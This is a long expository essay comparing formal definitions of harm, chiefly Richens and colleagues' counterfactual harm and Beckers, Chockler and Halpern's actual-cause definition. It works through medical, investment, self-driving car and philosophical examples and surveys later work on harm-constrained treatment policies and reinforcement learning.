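The expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the expected utility of the default. For a patient with utility u under the treatment and v under the default, the benefit is max{0, u − v} and the harm is max{0, v − u}. At least one of these is zero, so the benefit minus the harm is always u − v. Averaging over patients gives the theorem.

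It follows that an agent which maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm as such. It will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit, and treatment 2 offers exactly that exchange. To give harm more weight, Richens and colleagues replace the utility function with a harm-penalized utility,

V = U − λh,

where λ (lambda) is the agent's aversion to harm. If λ is zero, the agent maximises expected utility as before. If λ is positive, it accepts an extra unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. Any positive λ favours treatment 1 over treatment 2. Suppose, though, that only one patient in ten were allergic to treatment 2. Survival would rise to 90% and harm would fall to 0.05, so the average of V would be 0.9 − 0.05λ, against 0.8 for treatment 1. An agent would then choose treatment 2 if λ were below 2, and treatment 1 if it were higher.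 The theory leaves λ open, and the right value is a moral question about how much worse it is to kill one patient than to fail to save another.

Richens and colleagues argue that ordinary caution is no substitute for an aversion to harm. In their example, an investor, Alice, has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. They compare three versions of the assistant.

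1. The first maximises her expected return. It multiplies the investment by 20, so that a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000.
2. The second subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. With a small penalty it multiplies the investment, and with a larger one it cancels. It never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty, because the trade leaves the variance as it was.
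3. The third subtracts λ times the expected harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default. Cancelling can harm Alice, since the market might have paid more than $80, but the clever trade can't. This assistant multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and makes the trade if it is above.

The cautious assistant treats all variation in Alice's return as equally bad, whether the market or the assistant causes it. If Alice dislikes uncertainty enough, she might prefer a certain $80 to an average of $110, and cancelling would then serve her preferences. But she might also mind losing money through her assistant's decisions more than losing it through the market, and a rule based only on the final sum can't account for that.

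The third assistant is less protective than it sounds. With λ at 10, it gives harm eleven times the weight of benefit but still multiplies Alice's stake by 20. This is because Richens and colleagues use dollars as the utility, so a loss of $2,000 is only twenty times as bad as a loss of $100. If the larger loss would make Alice lose her home, dollars are a poor measure of her welfare, and changing U is the sensible correction. Raising λ would increase the penalty for small losses by the same proportion as for large ones.

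### Objectives that use outcomes alone

The main theoretical claim of Richens and colleagues concerns factual objectives. A factual objective, J(a, x, y), scores what actually happened, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average score. Examples include expected utility, cost functions and the usual rewards in machine learning. A score learned from human feedback also counts, even if the people giving the feedback were trying to discourage harm. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful (roughly, needlessly harmful) if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. No agent that maximises the average of V with a positive λ will take such an action, because the other action would have a higher average V.

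They prove that for any factual objective there is some change of environment after which the objective can lead to needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default. It also requires outcomes to matter enough to the user that, for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better for the user than the worst outcome of the other. Most patients meet this condition, but a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated does not.

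Two imaginary drugs, A and B, illustrate the idea behind the proof. Half of untreated patients survive, and 80% survive with either drug. In one hospital, everyone who dies after taking A would have died without it, while everyone who dies after taking B would have lived without it, so A has a harm of 0 and B has a harm of 0.2. In a second hospital, the drugs are the other way round. The two hospitals' records look the same, so any score based on actions and outcomes has the same average in both. If the score favours A, for example by penalising deaths from B more heavily, the agent does needless harm in the second hospital. If it favours B, the agent does needless harm in the first. If the drugs tie, the agent may pick the wrong one in either hospital.

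The theorem shows only that a bad environment exists, not that a deployed system is likely to encounter one. The proof also requires the agent to choose among options other than the default. A score that rewarded only the default action would never lead to needless harm as defined, because the default does no harm compared with itself. An agent with this score would be useless, but it is an exception to the theorem as worded.

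In the same two hospitals, the agent with the harm penalty avoids the wrong drug only if it has the correct causal model for the hospital it is in, and it can't work out from the records which model that is. The theorem therefore shows that outcome data are not enough to avoid needless harm, but leaves open where the missing information should come from. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without the true model could use an upper bound on harm instead. In the two hospitals that bound is 0.2 for both drugs, so it wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

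The theorem is also about causal information, not welfare. The definition of a needlessly harmful action includes U, so the proof gives no reason to think that counterfactual reasoning could replace a measure of welfare. If the definition of harm is right, the machine needs both.

### The aripiprazole study

Richens and colleagues tested the harm penalty on a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related disorders. The model, which other researchers had fitted to data from several randomised trials, predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose, as measured on a standard schizophrenia scale. The average improvement rises with the dose, levels off and then falls, and the strength of the effect varies randomly around the average. Richens and colleagues used the improvement as the utility and a dose of zero as the default, so a patient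 is harmed if their symptoms are worse with the drug than they would have been without it.

The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg can halve the expected harm with a 0.2% loss of effect, or reduce the harm by 90% with a 2% loss. By the paper's formula, the 90% reduction requires a dose of a little over 16 mg.

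The amounts behind these percentages are tiny. The paper's formula and fitted values give an average improvement of about 10.4 points at 19.3 mg, and only about four patients in a thousand do worse than they would have without the drug. Averaged over all patients, the expected harm is about 0.005 points, which is why even a λ of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg. Richens and colleagues defend such a large value by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

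The harm is small partly because the causal model assumes that symptom fluctuations unrelated to the drug would have been the same at any dose, so they cancel out when one compares a patient with and without treatment. If the fluctuations would have differed with the dose, more patients would count as harmed.

The choice of utility matters more. A reduction in symptoms is only part of a patient's welfare. The study counts side effects only if they show up on the symptom scale, yet patients and doctors would probably mention them first if asked how a high dose might do harm. It also treats a ten-point improvement as equally valuable for every patient, whether their symptoms go from severe to moderate or from mild to none. The study illustrates the method well enough, but it doesn't show that 17.3 mg is the dose that best balances the good and bad effects of aripiprazole.

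### Choosing a causal path

The basic formula compares everything that followed from the action with everything that would have followed from the default, so it has the same trouble with preemption as the account it formalises. To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues add a second version of the definition, path-specific harm, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. They illustrate it with two stories.

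In the first story, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, sees that Eve, a more skilful thief, is about to rob him, and steals $1 before Eve can act. Eve would have taken both dollars, but Alice's theft puts Bob on his guard, and Eve can no longer rob him. In the second story, Eve has captured Bob and means to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him, but she has a clear shot and kills him painlessly.

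Richens and colleagues represent both stories with the same model. Bob's utility is 2 if nobody does anything to him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve acts. Eve acts if and only if Alice doesn't. The default is that Alice does nothing. There are two ways to calculate the harm.

- For the *total* harm, we remove Alice's action and let everything else follow. Eve acts and Bob ends up at 0. He actually ended up at 1, so Alice did him no harm and indeed benefited him.
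- For the *direct* harm, we remove Alice's action but block its effect on Eve, who stays inactive as she actually was. Bob ends up at 2, so Alice did him a harm of 2 − 1 = 1.

Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues, following a judgement they take from the philosophical literature, say that the shooter did not. The two models are identical except for their labels, so no single calculation gives both answers. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct harm for the thief and the total harm for the shooter. They count the effect on Eve in the shooter's case because Alice fired in order to stop her. They add that shooting Bob was harmful when considered by itself, as the direct harm shows. On their view, "Did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous until we say which kind of harm we mean.

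This is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question, and statisticians also have to specify which causal paths interest them when they study a treatment's effects. But someone must choose between the two calculations before applying the formula, and the causal model and Bob's utilities cannot determine that choice because they are the same in both stories. The choice depends on Alice's reasons for acting, or on a view about which harm is morally relevant. When Knight chokes Phil, whom he would otherwise have dismembered, calculating the direct harm gives the expected result that Phil was harmed, while calculating the total harm gives the opposite result. An engineer who wanted a machine to apply the definition would have to foresee which cases resemble the thief's and which resemble the shooter's, or give the machine a way to tell.

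Richens and colleagues also leave the choice of default action to whoever uses the formula. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs if keeping them is the default. But a shop assistant who keeps clubs that Robin has already paid for does harm him, because the default is to hand them over.

### Later uses

Statisticians and computer scientists have since applied the same comparison to practical problems, usually replacing the user's utility with an outcome that appears in the data. Some of this work builds on older research in statistics. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), for example, takes the term "harm rate" from a 2013 paper. The harm rate of a rule for treating patients is the probability that a patient does worse under the rule than with no treatment. The paper presents a method for learning rules that keep this rate below a chosen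 limit, with a single yes-or-no outcome as the utility. Treating patients at random and rarely enough would meet the limit, so the aim is to find a rule that also does some good.

In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) extend the definition of Richens and colleagues to several treatments, and to cases where doctors already follow some policy and are considering a change, with the existing policy as the default. Their method seeks the largest average improvement while keeping the expected harm below a limit, even on the least favourable assumption about who would have done well under which treatment. They rank groups of patients by the expected gain from switching to the best treatment for that group, divided by the worst-case harm of the switch. In one of their examples, switching raises the chance of a good outcome from 15% to 65% in one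 group, and from 55% to 95% in another. As many as 15% of the first group might lose a good outcome by switching, against at most 5% of the second, where only 5% do badly on the best treatment. The scores are 0.50/0.15 ≈ 3.3 and 0.40/0.05 = 8, so the second group should switch first. Reanalysing a large breast cancer trial, I-SPY2, they found that accounting for harm could change which combinations of treatment and patient group deserved lower priority in further testing. They use the recorded outcome as the utility throughout.

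The choice of benchmark matters more when there are more than two treatments. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, point out that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can lead in a circle. Suppose one patient does best on A, next best on B and worst on C, while the order for a second is B, C, A and for a third is C, A, B. Switching everyone from B to A harms only the second patient, switching from A to C harms only the first, and switching from C to B harms only the third. Each switch helps the other two patients, yet after all three everyone is back on B. A single fixed default prevents the circle because each treatment then has one harm figure, and the treatments can be ranked by those figures.

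*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that helps experts classify things, such as medical images, by shortening the list of possible answers. The expert must choose from the shorter list. This raises accuracy on average, but it does harm if the software removes the right answer and the expert would have chosen it without help. The utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

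Straitouri and colleagues also reverse the comparison made by Richens and colleagues, who would observe experts using the software and ask how they would have done alone. That approach requires deploying a system that may be harmful in order to measure its harm. Straitouri and colleagues instead observe experts working alone and ask how they would have done with the software. They assume that removing wrong answers from a list never causes an expert to miss the right one. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when an expert was right alone and the right answer is not on the short list, so researchers can count such cases without deploying the software. No experiment can check the assumption for an individual expert. A weaker version about averages can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm.

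Straitouri and colleagues tried the method on two large sets of people's answers about blurred photographs. Every system that shortened the list did some harm, and the systems that made people most accurate all exceeded a limit of 1% on expected harm. These findings concern mistakes rather than welfare, since every wrong answer counts the same. They acknowledge this and suggest weighting errors by their consequences, which would again require judging how bad each mistake is for the patient.

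Several groups have applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward over a series of decisions. Richens and colleagues had already sketched how to subtract λ times the harm from the reward at each step. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) develops a similar method from other statisticians' work on the harm rate. In its main version, the system maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β has the same role as λ. This penalty depends only on how often harm occurs, so a patient who does slightly worse than on the reference treatment counts as much as one who does far worse. The paper also defines a measure that accounts for the size of the loss.

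Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, using a clinical outcome score as the utility and one of four drug combinations as the default. Without the harm penalty, the system had an average score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 13%, and the score fell to between 4.9 and 5.7, depending on β and on how closely a patient's outcomes under different drugs are assumed to be related. This relationship can't be estimated from the data, so Li and colleagues report results for several assumed values. The treatment policy recorded in the data had a lower score (3.35) and a higher harm rate (38.3%) than the system had with or without the penalty.

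In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an observer can tell how much harm an AI system expects its own actions to do. They assume that the system chooses as if it had an internal causal model that correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where we observe it. They show that even then, its behaviour only narrows the range of possible answers. In the example of the two treatments, a system that knew the survival rates could choose treatment 2 whether it expected the treatment to harm nobody or one patient in five, and both beliefs would fit everything an observer saw. They find that behaviour reveals even less about fairness, because it can't show whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or even close to fair.

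Bellot and colleagues measure utility with a yes-or-no variable that experimenters record, and they assume that the system is trying to maximise that variable. Harm in their sense is therefore a loss measured by the system's own target. In the original definition, U is the utility of the person affected, and the agent may be aiming at something else. If the target is a poor measure of people's welfare, a system could correctly expect to do no harm by that measure and still make people worse off.

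## Harm as causing an outcome below a default utility

Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard, very reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But if prescribing the standard drug is the default action, the formula from the previous section gives a harm of zero, because the doctor took that action. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to know whether the drug itself is harmful should use "no treatment" as the default. Beckers and colleagues prefer to make the default a level of utility, which need not result from any particular action. By their definition, an act or event harms a person, roughly, if it causes an outcome below that level rather than a better one. They also replace the but-for test with a broader notion of actual cause to handle preemption.

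### The test for an actual cause

Halpern developed the test in earlier work on causation. It asks the but-for question, but lets us hold some other facts as they actually were. Let X stand for the act or event and O for the outcome. What actually happened is X = x and O = o, and we want to compare it with an alternative act, x′, and another outcome, o′. Write O(x′, z) for the outcome in the causal model if we set X to x′ and hold some other variables, Z, at their actual values, z. Then X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than o′ if these conditions hold:

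- AC1: X = x and O = o both happened.
- AC2: For some choice of Z, O(x′, z) = o′, and o′ differs from o.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous. If X stands for several events together, no smaller selection of them would pass the test.

If Z is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. We may choose which variables to hold fixed, but each must keep its actual value.

In the heart attack case, let H be 1 if Batman has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits his body. Beckers and colleagues add two variables that record how he dies: S is 1 if the heart attack kills him, and K is 1 if the cannonball does. D is 1 if he dies. The equations are

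S = H

K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0; otherwise K = 0

D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1; otherwise D = 0.

The actual values of H, C, S and D are all 1, and K is 0 because he was already dead when the cannonball hit him. If we set H to 0 and let everything else follow, S becomes 0, the cannonball kills him, and D is still 1, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. But if we also hold K at its actual value of 0, neither the heart attack nor the cannonball kills him, and D is 0. The heart attack therefore passes AC2 and is an actual cause of his death. The cannonball is not an actual cause, because he dies of the heart attack without it, whichever facts we hold fixed.

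The result depends on the two extra variables. Suppose the model contained only H, C and D, with D = 1 if either H or C is 1. Without the heart attack, Batman would still die whether or not we held C fixed, so only the heart attack and the cannonball together would pass the test. This is the right model for the two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. In Halpern's theory, the two shots together caused his death, and each shot is part of a cause. If we apply the definition of harm to one shot at a time, we therefore get the same unsatisfying answer as we did by appealing to groups of events, that the gunmen harmed the man together but neither harmed him separately. The definition could be extended to parts of causes, but this would make it somewhat more complex.

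### Conditions for harm

Let u be the person's utility function and d the default utility. X = x harms the person if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- H1: u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The act causes a worse outcome rather than a better one.

It *strictly* harms the person if, for the same alternative, it also meets a third condition:

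- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would really have followed x′, with nothing held fixed. The alternative would not have made things even worse.

H2 makes precise an earlier proposal by the philosopher Thomas Bontly, who had left causation undefined. H1 is new. In the heart attack case, let life and the default both have utility 1, and death utility 0. Batman's death is below the default, and the heart attack caused him to die rather than survive, so H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, since he would have died without the heart attack too. The definition therefore counts the heart attack as a strict harm. In the version where Batman was in agony and wanted to die, the equations are the same, but H2 fails if survival has a lower utility than death.

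H1 keeps failures to benefit from counting as harm. If Robin's default is to have no golf clubs, Batman doesn't harm him by keeping his own clubs. H2 is also needed because the default may be out of reach. An operation may give a dying patient some relief but no permanent cure. If the default is good health, the operation leaves her below it but doesn't harm her, because she would have been worse off without it.

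Beckers and colleagues take another case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. Barney, who is sick, takes pill A and is partly cured. Taking pill B as well would have cured him fully, but without pill A nothing could have helped him. His utility is 2 for a full cure, 1 for a partial cure and 0 for no cure, and the default is 2. He ends up below the default, and taking pill A caused the partial cure. But it caused a partial cure *rather than no cure*, so H2 fails and pill A did not harm him. A definition that counted any cause of an outcome below the default as a harm would wrongly imply that it did.

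The definition also has sensible results for the four buttons, which would leave you at 10, 9, −9 and −10. Every alternative in the model counts, not just the button you would otherwise have pressed. With a default of 10, pressing B2 or B3 harms you. With a default of 0, pressing B3 harms you but pressing B2 doesn't. No default makes B2 harmful and B3 harmless, the result that Carlson and colleagues found unacceptable. Because every alternative counts, Knight also harms Phil by choking him, provided that leaving Phil alone is one of the alternatives and the default is that nobody hurts him.

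H1, H2 and H3 compare utilities only by their order, so ordinal utility is enough as long as the default is included in the ranking. Even a two-level utility function, which gives 0 to any outcome containing an event on a list of bad events and 1 to every other outcome, would fit the conditions.

### The car that hits the fence

Harm and strict harm differ in the case of the self-driving car, whose driver, Bob, has a utility of 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the safety fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The car could alert Bob, but the standard procedure gives him ten seconds to take over, and the collision is only eight seconds away. The manufacturer has therefore limited the software to two options in such cases: carry on (F = 0) or steer into the fence (F = 1). Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, FH be 1 if Bob's car hits the fence and CH be 1 if it hits the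 stationary car. The equations are

F = C

FH = F

CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0; otherwise CH = 0

O is 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if CH = 1 and FH = 0, and 1 if both FH and CH are 0.

The car steers into the fence, so FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5. We take the default utility to be 1, the utility of being uninjured.

1. H1 holds, since 0.5 is less than 1.
2. To test H2, set F to 0 and hold CH at its actual value of 0. Bob's car then hits nothing and O = 1. Steering into the fence therefore caused a minor injury rather than no injury, and H2 holds.
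3. To test H3, set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed. Bob's car hits the stationary car and O = 0. The alternative would have been worse, so H3 fails.

The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues prove that in any such case the alternative would have been a strict harm, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. The two verdicts differ only in unusual cases, where there are at least three levels of utility and the outcome would be better than the actual one if some facts were held fixed, but worse if none were.

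Bob disagrees with the manufacturer. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the stationary car and returned to his own lane. To represent his view, we add a third option, F = 2, in which the car alerts the driver and the result is O = 1. If we compare F = 1 with F = 2, Bob would have been uninjured under F = 2, and we don't need to hold anything fixed to show this. H1, H2 and H3 all hold, so the car strictly harmed him.

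Beckers and colleagues don't say who is right. The dispute is partly factual, about Bob's driving, and partly about which options belong in the model. If a manufacturer could exclude an option from the model by leaving it out of its software, it could easily avoid verdicts of strict harm, so a court would probably want to consider what better-designed software could have done.

The thief who robs Bob before a worse thief can and the marksman who kills him before a torturer can are cases with the same structure as the car. If the default is no robbery in the first case and survival in the second, the thief and the marksman each harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Richens and colleagues wanted different verdicts for the two cases and got them by choosing different causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this choice gives the modeler too much freedom to produce the desired result.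 But Beckers and colleagues could separate the cases only by choosing different defaults, which leaves the modeler similar freedom.

### The amount of harm

The conditions so far say only whether there was harm. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add a measure of how much. If X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

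max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

The total harm of X = x is the largest value of this expression over all the alternatives x′ and outcomes o′ that pass the causal test, or zero if none pass. The expression is the lower of the default utility and the better outcome's utility, minus the utility of what the person actually got. If a diner who has only $5 leaves a $1 tip where $20 is customary, the waiter's loss is $4, not $19. The harm is positive exactly when H1 and H2 hold, but the formula requires cardinal utility because it subtracts one utility from another.

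Richens and colleagues print the formula with a bracket in a different place, as max(0, min(d, u(o′) − u(o))). This caps the size of the loss at the default, when the default should cap the utility of the alternative outcome. If the actual outcome has utility 0.4, the alternative has utility 1 and the default utility is 0.5, the correct harm is 0.1, but their version gives 0.5.

Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out of the formula for simplicity, because they think it rarely matters, but it matters a great deal for a machine that is supposed to choose the least harmful option. For the car that hits the fence, the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. Had the car carried on and hit the stationary car, Bob's utility would have been 0. The only better outcome that passes the causal test would then have been the injury at the fence, so the harm would also have been min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. A car that minimised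 this quantity would rank the two crashes equally. If the injury at the fence were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, the harm would be 0.6 for hitting the fence and 0.4 for carrying on, so the car would choose to hit the stationary car, even though that crash is worse for Bob.

Beckers and colleagues mention a stricter alternative measure that sets the harm to zero whenever H3 fails. With the fence injury at 0.4, this measure gives a harm of 0 for the fence and 0.4 for carrying on, so the fence counts as less harmful. A designer who wanted a machine to act on the definition would therefore need H3.

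### The two treatments again

Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is survival, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2.

Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die of the disease. They would also have died untreated, so comparing treatment 1 with no treatment shows no harm. But the definition considers every alternative, including treatment 2, which would have saved 80% of these patients if allergy to it is independent of the traits that make treatment 1 fail. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Without the independence assumption, it could be anywhere from 0, if everyone who dies after treatment 1 is allergic to treatment 2, to 0.20, if none of them is.

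Treatment 2 also leaves 20% of patients dead, but here the treatment itself kills them. Richens and colleagues count a harm of only 0.1 because half of these patients would have died of the disease anyway. Beckers and colleagues treat that half as cases of preemption, like the heart attack. If we remove the treatment and hold fixed that the disease did not kill the patient, the patient lives. On their definition, the treatment therefore harmed everyone it killed, and the expected harm is 0.2.

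Under the same assumptions, half of the patients die if given no treatment. At least one of the treatments would have saved each of these patients, except those who were both resistant to the first and allergic to the second. The harm of giving no treatment is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.46.

| | Default action: no treatment | Default utility: survival |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 |
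| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Both definitions favour treatment 1 over treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object to the 0.16 because treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would have. Doctors would normally call it less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, not harmful to them. The objection has some merit, because the harm of treatment 1 was 0 before anyone invented treatment 2, and the invention raised it to 0.16 without changing what treatment 1 does to any patient. Someone who wants the usual medical comparison could leave treatment 2 out of the alternatives, but would then be choosing a baseline action much as Richens and colleagues do. Comparison with the best available treatment seems more reasonable when the doctor can tell which patients are allergic, as Richens and colleagues concede.

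### Risk and harm to many people

The figures of 0.16 and 0.20 are averages weighted by probability, and minimising such an average can be very conservative. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her completely, with a utility of 1, but would kill her with a small probability p. If the default is full health, minimising expected harm favours surgery whenever p is below one half, and so does maximising expected utility. If she has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm, while surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimising expected harm then favours the medication even if the risk of death is one in a million, because it ignores the benefit of being cured, which lies above the default. A person may reasonably refuse to risk a tolerable life, but few would refuse surgery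 at those odds.

For a policy that affects many people, the obvious method is to add up everyone's expected harm. If the harm to each person is either 0 or 1, and p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that each of n people suffers it, the total is p₁ + … + pₙ. A policy certain to harm one named person then counts the same as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of being the victim. Many people find the first policy worse. Beckers and colleagues consider a proposal by Heidari and colleagues, who apply a weighting function w to each probability before adding:

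w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ).

Research on how people judge risks suggests possible weights, but Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that people sometimes neglect very small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them. Whether the weights shrink or enlarge small probabilities can determine whether the lottery counts as less or more harmful than harming a named victim. Suppose the lottery gives each of 100 people a 1 in 100 chance of being harmed. If w(p) = p², which shrinks small probabilities, the lottery has a weighted harm of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, against 1 for the named victim. If w(p) = √p, which enlarges them, the lottery's weighted harm is 100 × 0.1 = 10. Only the first function fits the view that it is worse to single somebody out.

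Forced organ donation, another case in *Quantifying Harm*, supports adjusting the weights in the opposite direction. In the version best known from moral philosophy, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. If the default for everyone is to be alive, killing the donor causes a harm of 1, while letting the patients die causes a harm of 5 because the surgeon's choice caused them to die rather than survive. If the harms are simply added, killing the donor is therefore the less harmful choice.

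If the surgeon draws the donor by lot from 100 people, the lottery has a weighted harm of 10 with the square-root weights, and the rule forbids the operation. With the squared weights the harm is 0.01, and the rule recommends the operation even more strongly than before. So we need one kind of weight to condemn singling out a victim and the other to condemn the organ lottery. If the surgeon has already chosen the donor, neither kind helps, because a certain death counts as 1 in both. Beckers and colleagues accept that no single weighting fits every case, and Richens and colleagues object that there is no systematic way to choose one. The organ case seems to be a problem about what we may do to one person for the sake of others, which a different treatment of probabilities is unlikely to solve.

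Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, with the first harming people effectively at random and the second harming only members of one poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would think the second policy worse. *Quantifying Harm* therefore allows a penalty for harm concentrated on a group. A simple penalty could depend on the gap between the group's average harm and the whole population's. If the minority has 10,000 members, its average harm under the second policy is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the whole population, while the first policy produces no gap. Deciding which groups count and how large the penalty should be still requires judgments about fairness, which even perfect knowledge of each person's welfare would not settle.

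Beckers and colleagues recognise that adding different people's harms assumes a unit of harm to one person equals a unit of harm to another. Their original definition gives everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and everyone's worst a utility of 0, but as with the two travellers, putting people on the same scale doesn't make their losses comparable.

### Three counterexamples

Richens and colleagues think that the definition finds harm in too many places, and in one case too little. Their most difficult example concerns a drowning soldier. His officer stands on the bank, with a duty to help if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Let R be 1 if the officer attempts the rescue, S₁ and S₂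 be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and D be 1 if the soldier dies. The equations are

S₁ = R

S₂ = 1 − R

D = 0 if R = 1, S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 0; otherwise D = 1.

In fact R = 0, S₁ = 0, S₂ = 1 and D = 1. If we set R to 1 and hold S₁ at its actual value of 0, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction is an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of death, since otherwise the sharpshooter who killed the soldier did no harm either. H1 and H2 therefore hold. H3 doesn't rule out harm, because the soldier would also have died after a rescue attempt. By this definition the officer strictly harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

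Beckers and colleagues answer that this is an unsolved problem about causation in general, not about harm. They give a similar case in which an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot a man. One soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so the man dies either way. Saying that the officer caused the death sounds right if he gives the order and much less right if he doesn't, although the causal structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues mention that some theorists separate such cases by adding norms to the causal model, then set the problem aside.

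The counterexample succeeds against the definition as it stands. The definition gives the wrong verdict because we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, but we took the same kind of step to get the right verdict about the heart attack, when we held fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman. The definition lacks a rule that would permit one step and forbid the other. A similar problem arises in a case that Beckers and colleagues discuss themselves, in which a parent can save either of two children but not both. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch the choice to the second, both live, so the choice strictly harms the parent, whichever child the parent saves. Here too, the comparison is with an outcome that was never available. It also requires holding fixed part of the outcome, which seems to conflict with their own rule that one may intervene only on complete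 outcomes.

The second counterexample returns to the golf clubs. Batman keeps his clubs, which he has no obligation to give to Robin. He doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob Robin. She does so, but wouldn't have dared if Robin had been holding a golf club. The default must be above the utility of being robbed, since otherwise the definition implies that Eve did Robin no harm. But then it implies that Batman harmed Robin too, because keeping the clubs caused Robin to be robbed. Richens and colleagues think Batman merely failed to benefit Robin, as in the original case.

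Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harms Robin. They regard harm as morally neutral, applying to forest fires as well as to people, so Batman can harm Robin without deserving blame. They also point out that causing Robin to be robbed is much worse for him than causing him to have no clubs, and the formula reflects this difference. Suppose being robbed has a utility of 0, having neither the robbery nor the clubs 0.8, and having the clubs with no robbery 1. A default of 0.8 then gives a harm of min(0.8, 1) − 0 = 0.8, which attributes the loss from the robbery to Batman's choice but not the further loss from the missing clubs.

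This answer is consistent, and the definition can handle the case if we accept such a broad use of "harm". But the broad sense is awkward for a rule against doing harm, because anyone else who could have handed Robin a golf club that day also harmed him. A machine with perfect foresight that tried never to do harm in this sense would have to prevent every misfortune it could, including crimes by other people. Its designers would need a separate account of which harms it is responsible for. The morally neutral sense also makes the soldier case harder to repair. If the missing rule about what to hold fixed depends on people's duties, judgements of harm will no longer be morally neutral. A rule based only on what normally happens might keep them neutral, but we would then have to explain why the sharpshooters' unusual arrangement clears the officer.

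In the third case, Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals some amount, $K. Bob's colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K, so he ends up with $1 again. The natural default is the dollar he started with. His final utility is then equal to the default, H1 fails, and Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues find this wrong, since stealing is harmful whether or not somebody else makes good the loss. If we hold Eve's gift fixed and take away the theft, Bob would have had 1 + K dollars, so the formula gives

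max(0, min(d, 1 + K) − 1).

To make the harm equal to K, we would have to raise the default to at least 1 + K. But Bob had no reason to expect that much money, and the default would have to rise with the amount Alice chose to steal.

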